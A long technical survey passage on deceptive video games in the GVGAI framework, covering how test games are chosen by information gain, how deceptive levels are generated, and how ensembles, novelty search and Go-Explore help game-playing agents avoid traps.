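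Long games take many tokens and hours to test. With Li and colleagues' prompts, reasoning models used about 8,000 tokens per move, so a full 1,500-tick game of Invest would take about 12 million. At o3-mini's typical 36 seconds per move, it would last 15 hours. Asking for ten moves at a time would cut the prompts to 150. Jiwatode and colleagues found that planning several moves at once improved win rates and reduced the average time per move. Planning ahead this way suits Invest and Flower, where nothing chases the avatar, but in DeceptiZelda a spider could reach the avatar before the model could react.

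## Selecting and generating test games

GVGAI has more than a hundred games, and few testers have the resources to run every agent on all of them, especially when a language model can use millions of tokens on one game of Invest. Most testers choose a handful of games instead, and that choice can determine which agent ranks first.

### How the choice of games changes a ranking

The 2018 results of Anderson and colleagues show how large the effect can be. On Butterflies and the first level of DeceptiCoins, AtheneAI passed all 20 runs and Greedy Search passed 19, while IceLab, the best agent over the whole suite, passed 12. On Flower, the third level of DeceptiCoins and the first mints level, IceLab passed all 30 runs, and AtheneAI and Greedy Search passed none. A tester who used only Butterflies and the first level of DeceptiCoins would have ranked Greedy Search second out of 36 agents, but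 it came 33rd in the published ranking.

Anderson concluded that the winner of the GVGAI competition depends as much on the choice of games as on the agents' abilities. Two games that require the same skill give that skill double weight, just as a decathlon with both a 100-metre and a 200-metre sprint might favour runners.

The choice of test games can also affect which agent wins when the games are not deceptive. Stephenson, Anderson and colleagues (2018), in *A Continuous Information Gain Measure to Find the Most Discriminatory Problems*, looked for the main patterns in how agents' results varied across 108 games. Ten patterns accounted for 80.1% of the variation, and seven different agents came first on at least one of them. An organiser who picked only games that follow one pattern could be almost certain that the leading agent for that pattern would win.

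### Measuring how well a game separates agents

Stephenson and colleagues proposed choosing games by information gain, which is how much a game's result helps a tester identify the agent that played it. It is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to decide between two equally likely agents.

A simple version would sort the agents' average results into bins and count two agents as distinguishable if they fall in different bins. But averages of 0.49 and 0.50 could land in different bins even though a repeat of the experiment might reverse them. With narrow enough bins, nearly every game would seem to identify every agent. Stephenson and colleagues therefore treat each agent's results on a game as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For each pair of agents i and j, they calculate how well agent j would explain agent i's average result:

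f(i, j) = exp(−(μᵢ − μⱼ)² / (2(σᵢ + σⱼ)²)) / (σᵢ + σⱼ).

Dividing by the total over all agents turns this into a probability,

p(j | i) = f(i, j) / Σₖ f(i, k).

These probabilities form a confusion matrix, with one row for each agent that might really be playing and one column for each agent the tester might take it for. If all n agents are equally likely at the start, the information gain is

I = log₂ n + (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ p(j | i) log₂ p(j | i).

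The first term is the tester's uncertainty before seeing a result. The second term is negative or zero and subtracts the uncertainty that remains afterward.

Anderson gives an example with two agents. In the first game they average 60 and 15 points, each with a standard deviation of 10. The two deviations add up to 20, so the wrong agent explains a result exp(−45²/800) ≈ 0.080 times as well as the right one. The probability of identifying the right agent is 1/1.080 ≈ 0.926, and the probability of confusing it with the other is 0.074. Both rows of the matrix contain these two numbers. The remaining uncertainty is

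−0.926 log₂ 0.926 − 0.074 log₂ 0.074 ≈ 0.380 bits,

and the game provides 1 − 0.380 = 0.620 bits.

In the second game, the agents average 30 and 15 points with a standard deviation of 5. The gap is 1.5 times the combined deviation, down from 2.25. The probabilities are about 0.755 and 0.245, and the game provides only 0.197 bits. A game on which both agents had the same mean and deviation would provide none.

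Repeated plays can partly make up for a less informative game. Averaging four plays of the second game reduces the standard deviation from 5 to 2.5 and raises the information to about 0.91 bits. That is more than a single play of the first game provides, so the better choice may depend on how long each game takes.

To combine several games, Stephenson and colleagues multiply the values of f from each game before calculating the probabilities. The result is approximate because the method uses each agent's average result and ignores unusually lucky or unlucky plays. In Anderson's example, the calculation gives 0.830 bits for the two games together, slightly more than the 0.817 bits obtained by adding their separate values. Two independent measurements can't provide more information together than the sum of what each provides alone, so the figures are better for ranking games than as exact quantities.

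### Which games told the agents apart

Stephenson and colleagues applied the measure to 27 agents from past competitions, using 102 existing GVGAI games and the six new games from the deceptive suite. They recorded 3,990,760 complete plays, an average of about 1,369 per agent per game. With 27 agents, no set of games can provide more than log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 bits.

They ranked the games by the information in the agents' scores, in their win rates, and in both together.

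| Deceptive game | By score | By win rate | By both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | 1st, 1.62 bits | No information | 2nd, 1.62 bits |
| Flower | 7th, 0.87 bits | No information | Outside the top ten |
| SisterSaviour | Outside the top ten | Outside the top ten | Outside the top ten |
| DeceptiCoins, DeceptiZelda, WaferThinMints, Butterflies | Outside the top ten | Outside the top ten | Outside the top ten |

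Invest's 1.62 bits are about as much information as sorting the agents perfectly into three equal groups would give. Stephenson and colleagues attribute this to the wide range of possible scores. The win rate gives no information because every agent in their data lost Invest, including any that lasted until time ran out. The 2018 paper says that an agent that lasts that long wins. If GVGAI-LLM used the version that nobody can win, GPT-4o-mini's 0% win rate on Invest does not reflect how it handled its coins.

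The combined ranking puts Freeway first, with 1.89 bits. In Freeway, the avatar crosses a busy road to reach a flag worth 10 points, and loses 5 points and one of its five lives whenever a vehicle hits it. But Stephenson and colleagues calculated the combined figures as if score and win rate were independent, which they acknowledge may be wrong. For the game Tercio, the two measures were perfectly correlated, and each provided 1.10 bits alone. The second measure therefore adds almost nothing, and the combined figure should also be about 1.10, but it is 1.45. The figure for Invest isn't inflated in this way, because only its score varies, so Freeway's lead over Invest may be partly an artefact.

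The researchers chose ten games by starting with the most informative one, then repeatedly adding the game that contributed the most new information to the set. Taking the ten highest-ranked games would have wasted plays on games that provide the same information.

| Order | Game | Total bits | Bits added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Freeway | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| 2 | Invest | 3.08 | 1.19 |
| 3 | Labyrinthdual | 3.82 | 0.74 |
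| 4 | Tercio | 4.23 | 0.41 |
| 5 | SisterSaviour | 4.41 | 0.18 |
| 6 | Avoidgeorge | 4.54 | 0.13 |
| 7 | Escape | 4.60 | 0.06 |
| 8 | Whackamole | 4.64 | 0.04 |
| 9 | Chopper | 4.67 | 0.03 |
| 10 | Watergame | 4.68 | 0.01 |

The first four games provide 89% of the possible information, and the last three together add less than 0.1 bits, so a tester with a small budget could stop after five or six. Intersection had the third-highest combined score but was not selected, probably because it resembles Freeway. SisterSaviour was outside the top ten on every measure but was selected fifth because it separated agents that were hard to tell apart using the first four games.

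This selection method is greedy. It takes the best game at each step and never reconsiders, so it could miss a pair of games that are useful mainly in combination. An exhaustive search would have to compare about 39 trillion sets of ten games. But the total is already within 0.1 bits of the maximum, so a better search could improve it only slightly.

### Separating agents is not the same as testing foresight

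Flower has the seventh-highest information by score, but even random play does well on it, so differences in score don't show which agents planned to wait. Similarly, Invest's information is higher because it separates agents that invest from agents that don't, regardless of whether those that don't are avoiding every loss or are just short-sighted.

A game can score well on this measure even if no agent does better than another. Suppose two agents both average 50 points, one with a standard deviation of 10 and the other with a standard deviation of 1. The formula gives this game about 0.22 bits, more than the second game in Anderson's example, only because one agent is more consistent.

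A game may also test foresight well but provide almost no information about how current agents differ. If every current agent dies in DeceptiZelda's corridor, their results look alike and the game ranks low. It would become informative once someone built an agent that could get through. Stephenson and colleagues say that their list depends on the agents they ran, and that games that are now too hard could help distinguish agents in the future.

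More recent work on selecting tasks has the same limitation. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, proposes keeping only tasks solved in 30–70% of past attempts. A task with pass rate p carries information proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. Across eight benchmarks for current AI agents, the rule cut the number of tasks by 44–70% and largely preserved the agents' ranking. It also ranked agents more reliably than a greedy method when the agents changed.

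Ndzomga's rule would keep six of the 11 levels in the first 2018 experiment. The same agents would lead as on the full suite, with IceLab, Return42 and YoloBot in the top three places by total passes and YBCriber tied for fourth. But the rule would drop SisterSaviour, both levels of DeceptiZelda, and the mints level with an exit. It would keep the mints level without an exit, which served as the comparison. A tester would get nearly the same ranking from about half the runs, but would lose the best evidence that a trap had caused the failures.

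A tester interested in foresight should therefore start with games that exploit the right shortcut and have a matched level without the trap, and only then use information gain to choose among them. The choice should also be checked on agents that did not influence it. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which selects tasks for computer-using agents, leaves out one agent at a time, chooses a subset of tasks from the other agents' results, and compares the left-out agent's scores on the subset and the full benchmark. Stephenson and colleagues used the same 27 agents to choose their ten games and to calculate the games' information, so their figure of 4.68 bits doesn't show how well the set would place a new agent.

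### Finding traps in existing games

A tester can also search the existing library for deceptive games. Stephenson and colleagues calculated the correlation between agents' win rates and their scores in each game. It was perfect in 13 games and lowest in Painter, at −0.90. The player in Painter wins by making all the tiles the same colour in as few steps as possible, but earns a point for every change of colour, so a quick win usually brings a lower score.

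Stephenson and colleagues take a strong negative correlation between win rate and score as a sign of a greed trap. Finding candidates this way takes little effort, but it also picks up games where winning and scoring are different goals, and the tester then has to decide which goal counts. It would miss Flower and Invest, because a correlation can't be calculated when the win rate doesn't vary.

### Generating deceptive levels

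Writing levels by hand is slow. In *Deceptive Level Generator*, Zafar, Mujtaba and colleagues describe a program that adds traps to existing GVGAI games by writing new level maps without changing the rules. They examined 91 games and found 31 suitable. In the others, the generator produced unplayable levels, or the game lacked the objects that a trap needs.

The program first reads the game's description and sorts its objects into types, such as the avatar, goals, collectible items and harmful objects. It then fills a 12 × 12 grid according to the type of trap:

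- For a greed trap, it divides the grid into a narrow part and a wide part, with the avatar, goal and walls along the dividing row. The wide part gets collectible items, and the narrow part gets both collectible items and harmful objects.
- For a smoothness trap, it divides the grid in the middle. One half gets only collectible items and is safe, while the other holds a longer route with harmful objects as well.
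- For a generality trap, it makes three levels. The first two keep harmful objects away from the goal, so that an agent learns to ignore them, and the third puts them next to it.

These levels only partly match the traps they are named after. The greed trap has no wall or other irreversible step between an early reward and a larger later one, and an agent may be able to collect everything in the safe part and leave. In the smoothness trap, the algorithm doesn't make the dangerous route more valuable, so avoiding it may be the best strategy. The generality trap only works on an agent that remembers earlier levels, because for a planner that starts each level afresh, the third level is just a level with enemies near the exit.

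Zafar and colleagues generated five levels for each of five games and tested ten agents on them. The average win rate was 28%. Number27, a portfolio agent, won 52% of the time, and an agent that looks only one step ahead won 8%. No agent won a level of SolarFox, in which the player's spaceship can't stop moving.

The paper assigns each agent a weakness, such as greed traps for the sample Monte Carlo tree search agent, but each agent faced only five greed levels and five smoothness levels. Zafar and colleagues write that each agent played every level several times, yet their total of 250 levels played equals one play of each level per agent. If the agents did play each level only once, one lucky win would change an agent's win rate on either type of level by 20 percentage points. The researchers also didn't test the agents on ordinary levels of the same games or separately check that the generated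 levels could be solved. The failures on SolarFox could therefore come from the traps, the difficulty of the game, or unwinnable levels.

*Deceptive Level Generation for Angry Birds* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2021) describes a later generator that deals with some of these problems. In Angry Birds, the player shoots birds from a slingshot to kill pigs and can't change the order of the birds. The generator makes six kinds of deceptive level, each with its own solution. To punish greed, it combines an easy structure containing many pigs with a harder one containing few, and puts the birds needed for the harder structure first. An agent that uses those birds on the easy structure makes an irreversible mistake, because it can no longer clear the level.

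The program then tries its solution in a physics simulator and discards levels where the solution fails. With this check switched off, the solution worked in 81% of the greed levels and in up to 95% of levels of the other kinds.

Gamage and colleagues also measure deceptiveness as the average share of other known strategies that fail on a level. The greed levels scored 0.95 out of 1. But a level that is merely hard, or even impossible, would also score close to 1. To show that the trap causes these failures, they would need to change only the order of the birds and see whether the simple strategies began to work.

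Language models can now write whole games as well as levels. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025) describes a benchmark of two-player games written by language models, with opponents trained by reinforcement learning. Testers can replace games that have leaked into training data and adjust the difficulty by choosing weaker or stronger opponents. A generated deceptive game would still need a known best strategy and a version without the trap, because an agent can lose to a strong opponent without having followed the bait.

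### Evolving games to defeat a chosen agent

Anderson and colleagues write that their data would already let them build a game to defeat any agent on their list. They also think it is possible to design a set of games that would rank any chosen agent last. They suggest using a genetic algorithm to create new VGDL games, keeping the sets that best discriminate between existing agents. Information gain could serve as the fitness score.

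To generate games that defeat one particular agent, the algorithm could use a fitness score equal to the best result of any other agent minus the target's result. The comparison is essential because the easiest way to make one agent fail is to make the game impossible. Even so, the algorithm might exploit a trivial weakness. For example, if the target always breaks ties by going right, the algorithm could put the best path on the left.

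The search would take a lot of computing time but would be feasible. If 27 agents each play a candidate game ten times, for 2,000 steps at 40 milliseconds per step, the evaluation takes six hours of computing time. Searching 5,000 candidates would take about five days on the 243 processor cores that Stephenson and colleagues used. Many plays would end early, so the actual time could be much shorter.

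If a tester can build a set of games that puts any chosen agent last, then finishing last on such a set shows only that the agent has a weakness, not how good it is compared with others. In the second 2018 experiment, for instance, depth-first search passed SisterSaviour in 3 of 20 runs and IceLab never did, so a ranking based on that level alone would put IceLab lower. But across all eleven levels, IceLab passed 113 of its 220 runs, while depth-first search passed only those 3.

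A fairer comparison would evolve games against each agent with the same search budget and record how many candidate games the algorithm tried before it found one that deceived the agent. If this took 20 candidates for one agent and 2,000 for another, the second agent would be harder to deceive, at least with games of that kind.

Other proposals change how testers summarise the results. Anderson mentions Nash averaging, a method by David Balduzzi and colleagues that lets testers include every available game and adjusts for games that are too easy and agents that are too weak. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) looks for the best agent on each game instead of estimating general performance. This avoids the need to choose a representative set, but a tester who wants to know whether an agent resists traps in general still has to decide which games to include.

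## Building agents that get past the traps

A developer who knows which shortcut a trap exploits can try to remove that shortcut from the agent. The simplest change is to give the agent more computing time, but doubling OLETS's time per move did not help it on the deceptive games. Other remedies change what the agent looks for or how it organises its search, but each adds a new assumption that a game designer can exploit.

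### Ensembles with different aims

Anderson's main proposal is an ensemble decision system, in which several algorithms play one game together. Each algorithm, called a voice, searches from the current state and returns an opinion, which is an action and a number rating how good it looks. An arbiter then picks one action. An ensemble uses all its voices throughout the game, whereas a portfolio agent normally commits to one algorithm for the whole game. Anderson hopes that when a trap catches one voice, another will avoid it.

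The voices can share a search method and differ only in how they value a state. In the most successful version, both are copies of OLETS, and the arbiter picks the opinion with the highest value. One voice values a state by the change in score. The other gives 100 for reaching a square the avatar hasn't visited and a negative value for staying on squares it has. Both give 10,000 for a win and −10,000 for a loss. Each voice gets 19 of the 40 milliseconds, after one is set aside for the arbiter.

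The scale of these numbers largely determines how the ensemble plays. The first voice values a coin at 1, while the second values a new square at 100, so the ensemble will usually explore until no new squares are nearby. This should help in games like Invest, where an agent has to give up points to make progress. It should not help with distant rewards, because each voice has less time to search than OLETS has alone.

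Anderson, Rodgers and colleagues compared six ensembles with six of the framework's sample agents on 28 games, with 150 runs per game. The last column below shows an ensemble that does nothing on every other step so that each voice gets the full 40 milliseconds.

| Game | OLETS alone | OLETS ensemble | Ensemble that acts every other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SisterSaviour | 0.7% | 39.3% | 33.3% |
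| Lemmings | 0% | 8.0% | 28.7% |
| Missilecommand | 48.7% | 22.0% | 22.7% |
| Chopper | 99.3% | 76.0% | 16.0% |
| Plaqueattack | 96.0% | 30.0% | 0% |
| All 28 games | 55.7% | 53.6% | 45.5% |

Ensembles took 118 of the 119 wins on SisterSaviour, and OLETS alone took the other. Anderson, Rodgers and colleagues attribute this to the ensembles' ability to forgo an immediate reward. A simpler explanation may be that the exploring voice favors moving onto new squares. A rescue moves the avatar onto the hostage's square, which is new and which the voice scores at 100, while an attack leaves the avatar where it was. A tester could swap the two controls, so that stepping onto a hostage kills and attacking rescues. If the ensembles then started killing hostages, their original wins had little to do with planning for the larger reward.

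In Lemmings, the player loses a point for each piece of wall removed but has to remove walls so the lemmings can reach the exit. No sample agent ever won, but five of the six ensembles did. In Invest, every sample agent averaged 5 points or less, while an ensemble with four voices averaged 123. An explorer passes these games by walking into walls and bankers that a score-seeking agent would avoid. It can also walk into bankers it can't afford. An ensemble of two Monte Carlo tree searches lost some games of Invest, although the same search alone lost none.

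Exploring hurt performance badly in games where the avatar has to stay near something. In Missilecommand the avatar defends cities from missiles, and in Plaqueattack it defends teeth from food on particularly large levels. The exploring agent wandered off, and by the time it could see a loss coming, it was too far away to prevent it.

The OLETS ensemble won slightly fewer runs than OLETS across all 28 games, but it won at least once in 27 games, compared with 25 for OLETS. Anderson, Rodgers and colleagues count this as greater generality. Counting games with at least one win is a weak measure, since the random agent won at least once in 15 games and an agent that looks one step ahead in only 12.

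In a later thesis, Anderson compared 21 agents over 32 games, with 250 runs per game. On the eight games treated as deceptive, the OLETS ensemble won 78.3% of its runs, OLETS alone won 69.8%, and the portfolio agent YoloBot won 66.6%. A version of the ensemble that ran its two voices in parallel, with 40 milliseconds each, won 79.4%. In the thesis's table, the competition agent adrienctx is third with 73.6%, a tenth of a point ahead of the next ensemble, although Anderson writes that ensembles took the top three places. Over all 32 games, the OLETS ensemble won 59.1% and the strongest agent, YBCriber, won 78.5%.

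These are win rates, which count the quick exit in DeceptiCoins as a success. In that game, the ensemble won more often than OLETS alone (86.4% against 80.0%) but scored lower. On a scale from 0 for the lowest average score to 1 for the highest, OLETS scored 0.44 and the ensemble 0.20. Both voices assign 10,000 to any win, so neither gains by passing up the first exit it finds. Adding the explorer seems to have made the ensemble more likely to fall for this trap.

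The ensemble's average lead of 8.5 percentage points on the eight deceptive games equals a total of 68 points. DeceptiCoins accounts for 6.4 of these and WaferThinMints for 18, as its win rate rose from 79.6% to 97.6%. Flower adds none because no agent can lose it. Most of the rest probably came from SisterSaviour and Lemmings, as in the first comparison. Anderson treats a win on WaferThinMints as a sign that the agent escaped the trap, but an agent that survives without eating any mints also wins.

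The win rate depends heavily on which voices are combined. With tree search in place of OLETS, adding an explorer cut the win rate on the mints from 82.4% to 39.2%. A pessimist, which searches for the worst outcomes, instead raised it to 94.4%, but this pair never won SisterSaviour. When Anderson paired YoloBot with an exploring OLETS, the win rate rose from 66.6% to 71.6% on the deceptive games but fell from 74.3% to 57.0% over all games.

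Anderson also tried an arbiter that adds up the values all the voices give each action, so it can choose a compromise that no voice ranked first. This ensemble won only 35.7% of its runs across all games, and Anderson saw it hesitate, probably because the voices' values were badly balanced. On Flower, though, it averaged 458 points, against 301 for the ordinary ensemble. Hesitation gives the flowers time to grow, so this is another high score that doesn't require patience.

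### Novelty search

An ensemble still has one component that follows the score. Novelty search drops the objective and rewards an agent for behaving differently from its predecessors. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) uses a finger trap to illustrate how following an objective can fail. The trap is a woven tube that tightens when someone pulls their fingers apart. To escape, they must first push their fingers together, which looks like a step backward.

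Their method evolves neural networks, but it selects them by novelty instead of fitness. The novelty of a behaviour x is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours on record,

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour among the current population and an archive of behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. As one region fills up, new behaviours there earn less, and the search moves elsewhere. The program still checks every network against the goal, so it knows when to stop.

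Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search against ordinary fitness-based search on simulated robots in two mazes. The fitness score was how close a robot finished to the goal, so robots that ended in dead ends near the goal scored well. Novelty search compared only where the robots finished, without using the goal's position. Each method had 40 runs per maze, with up to 250,000 robots tested in a run.

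| Selection method | Easier maze solved | Harder maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the easier maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, while search guided by the closeness score needed about 56,000. On the harder maze, search guided by the closeness score did no better than random selection.

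Novelty search does worse when useless new behaviours are easy to produce, but the number of measurements used to describe behaviour matters much less. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the harder maze, robots could earn novelty by driving off into the empty area outside. Novelty search then succeeded in 5 of 100 runs, and the closeness score in 2 of 100. In the enclosed maze, recording a robot's position 200 times during a run, which makes 400 numbers, did not significantly slow the search.

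The main difficulty in applying novelty search to deceptive games is choosing what counts as different behaviour, and a developer who picks the right description has already supplied part of the solution. In SisterSaviour, describing behaviour by the numbers of hostages killed and rescued gives only ten possible values, and novelty search would reward finding each of them, including three rescues. Describing it by score would not distinguish one killing from two rescues, since each earns 2 points. In the maze, describing robots only by their fitness reduced the number of successful runs from 39 to 11.

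Novelty search should suit DeceptiCoins, where the two exits are different places, as long as the program also records the best total score. In Flower, it could not distinguish patient play from impatient play if it compared only final positions. It also needs thousands of complete games, so it can train an agent in advance but can't replace a planner's 40-millisecond search.

### Go-Explore

An agent that explores can find a promising place, wander away and never get back. Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet, Joost Huizinga and colleagues introduced in 2019, addresses this by keeping an archive of states. It groups similar states into cells, for example by shrinking the screen to a coarse image. It then picks a cell, returns to it by reloading the saved game, and explores from there with random moves, archiving any new cells and the moves that led to them. A second phase trains a neural network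 to reproduce the best routes reliably when the game varies.

Its best-known results are on two Atari games in which rewards are rare. On Montezuma's Revenge, it averaged over 43,000 points, almost four times the previous best, and over 650,000 when given some hand-written knowledge of the game. On Pitfall, where no earlier program had scored above zero without human demonstrations, it averaged almost 60,000 with hand-written knowledge. Bontrager and colleagues compare the large level of DeceptiCoins to Montezuma's Revenge, because random exploration comes nowhere near the reward in either game.

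These scores are now out of date. A version of Go-Explore published in 2021 could train the agent to return to a chosen state by itself, so it doesn't need to reload saved games. *Intelligent Go-Explore*, which Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune presented in 2025, uses a language model to choose which saved states to return to and what to try there.

During training, Go-Explore can undo the move that makes a greed trap irreversible in normal play. In DeceptiCoins, after the wall closes on the left, it can reload the game at the fork and try the right. It should also help in DeceptiZelda, because it can save the game at each safe square in the corridor and continue from there instead of surviving the whole corridor in one attempt.

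Go-Explore's weak point is how it defines a cell. When two routes reach the same cell, it keeps the one with the higher score. If the cells in SisterSaviour record only the avatar's position, a route that has killed a hostage, for 2 points, will replace one that has rescued a hostage, for 1. In Invest, the same kind of cell would make Go-Explore discard the state just after a payment and keep one on the same square with the points unspent. Cells that also recorded rescued hostages and absent bankers would prevent both mistakes, but Go-Explore would have many more cells to explore.

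### Planning in larger steps

For DeceptiCoins, Bontrager and colleagues suggest treating a whole path as one action. If each path takes twelve moves, this reduces about 2.2 billion possible sequences to two options, and the far path would be one of them for a learning agent to try. They argue for this remedy but did not measure its effect, although other researchers had already explored such actions in GVGAI agents.

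A cruder version, in which the agent repeats each chosen action several times, needs no knowledge of the map. Checking every plan of three single moves takes 258 calls to the forward model. If the agent makes each move three times in a row, the same search takes 774 calls, within the roughly 900 available in 40 milliseconds, and reaches nine moves ahead instead of three. Random rollouts also travel farther. In a long corridor, thirty random moves typically take the avatar about three squares from its start, while ten random choices repeated three times each take it more than five.

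Larger steps let an agent look further ahead, so they should help most with DeceptiCoins and with the waiting in Flower. But the best play may require stopping partway through a step. In level 3 of the 2018 DeceptiCoins, an agent that can only choose between the whole safe path and the whole risky one fails either way, because it can't leave the risky path early. An agent committed to three moves at a time may also be unable to dodge a spider or stop after the ninth mint. It could plan in large steps and reconsider after every move, but its search would still not include a plan that turns at the right moment.

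### Traps for curious agents

Most of these remedies make the agent explore more, and Anderson and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that a designer could respond with a game that punishes exploration. The punishment has to come too late for the agent's forward model to show it. In an existing game, Waitforbreakfast, the player must sit at a table until a waiter brings the food, and getting up early loses the game. The OLETS ensemble still did better there than OLETS alone. Its exploring voice also scores a loss as −10,000, and the forward model shows that loss as soon as the voice evaluates getting up.

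A stronger trap would delay the penalty beyond the agent's planning horizon. For example, each new square the avatar enters could release a spider that reaches the avatar 30 moves later, while the coins all lie along one short path. An agent that follows the coins would meet few spiders, but one that explores would release dozens before it saw the first. In the matched version, the spiders would never arrive.

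The other approach is to offer novelty that never runs out. Some learning agents earn a curiosity reward equal to the error in their predictions of what they will see next. Suppose a screen shows squares that turn black or white at random. If black is 0 and white is 1, the best prediction for each square is 0.5, which always leaves a squared error of 0.25. The error for an ordinary corridor falls toward zero as the agent learns, so the screen eventually becomes the most rewarding thing in the game. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. A tester can check whether the noise caused a failure by freezing the picture and seeing whether the agent moves on.

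Such a screen would not affect Anderson's exploring voice, because it counts only the avatar's positions. The equivalent trap for this voice is empty space. The large levels of Plaqueattack already work as such a trap, though nobody designed them to. The open ground outside Lehman and Stanley's maze had the same effect on novelty search.

### Does passing known traps predict passing new ones?

The first 2018 experiment allows a rough check of whether resistance to traps is one general ability. If it were, the seven planners that always passed the first level of DeceptiCoins should do better on every other level than the 16 that never passed it.

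| Other level | Pass rate of the 7 that always passed | Pass rate of the 16 that never passed |
|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins 2 | 30% | 19% |
| DeceptiCoins 3 | 64% | 26% |
| Invest | 71% | 24% |
| WaferThinMints with an exit | 43% | 8% |
| WaferThinMints without an exit | 57% | 63% |
| Flower | 37% | 35% |
| Butterflies | 41% | 45% |
| DeceptiZelda, both levels | 3% | 3% |
| SisterSaviour | 3% | 4% |

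Success on DeceptiCoins carried over to some levels but not others. The link with the mints makes sense because the version with an exit also tempts an agent to leave before it has collected enough points. The link with Invest is harder to explain, but it held up in the second experiment, where participating agents from the group of seven passed 35% of their runs, compared with 3% for those from the group of 16. On the last five rows, passing DeceptiCoins did not predict success. With only seven agents in one group, small differences mean little, and almost every agent failed DeceptiZelda and SisterSaviour.

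The ensembles' results were also uneven. The OLETS ensemble improved greatly on SisterSaviour but collected fewer points on DeceptiCoins. A developer who tunes an agent until it passes a fixed set of games has therefore shown only that it resists those traps, and perhaps others that exploit the same shortcut.

In a fairer test, the developer would finish the agent before someone else designs the games. Some of the new games should use different objects and rules to exploit the shortcut that the remedy is supposed to remove. At least one should exploit the remedy itself. For the OLETS ensemble, that could be a level with a few coins to guard and a large empty hall next door.
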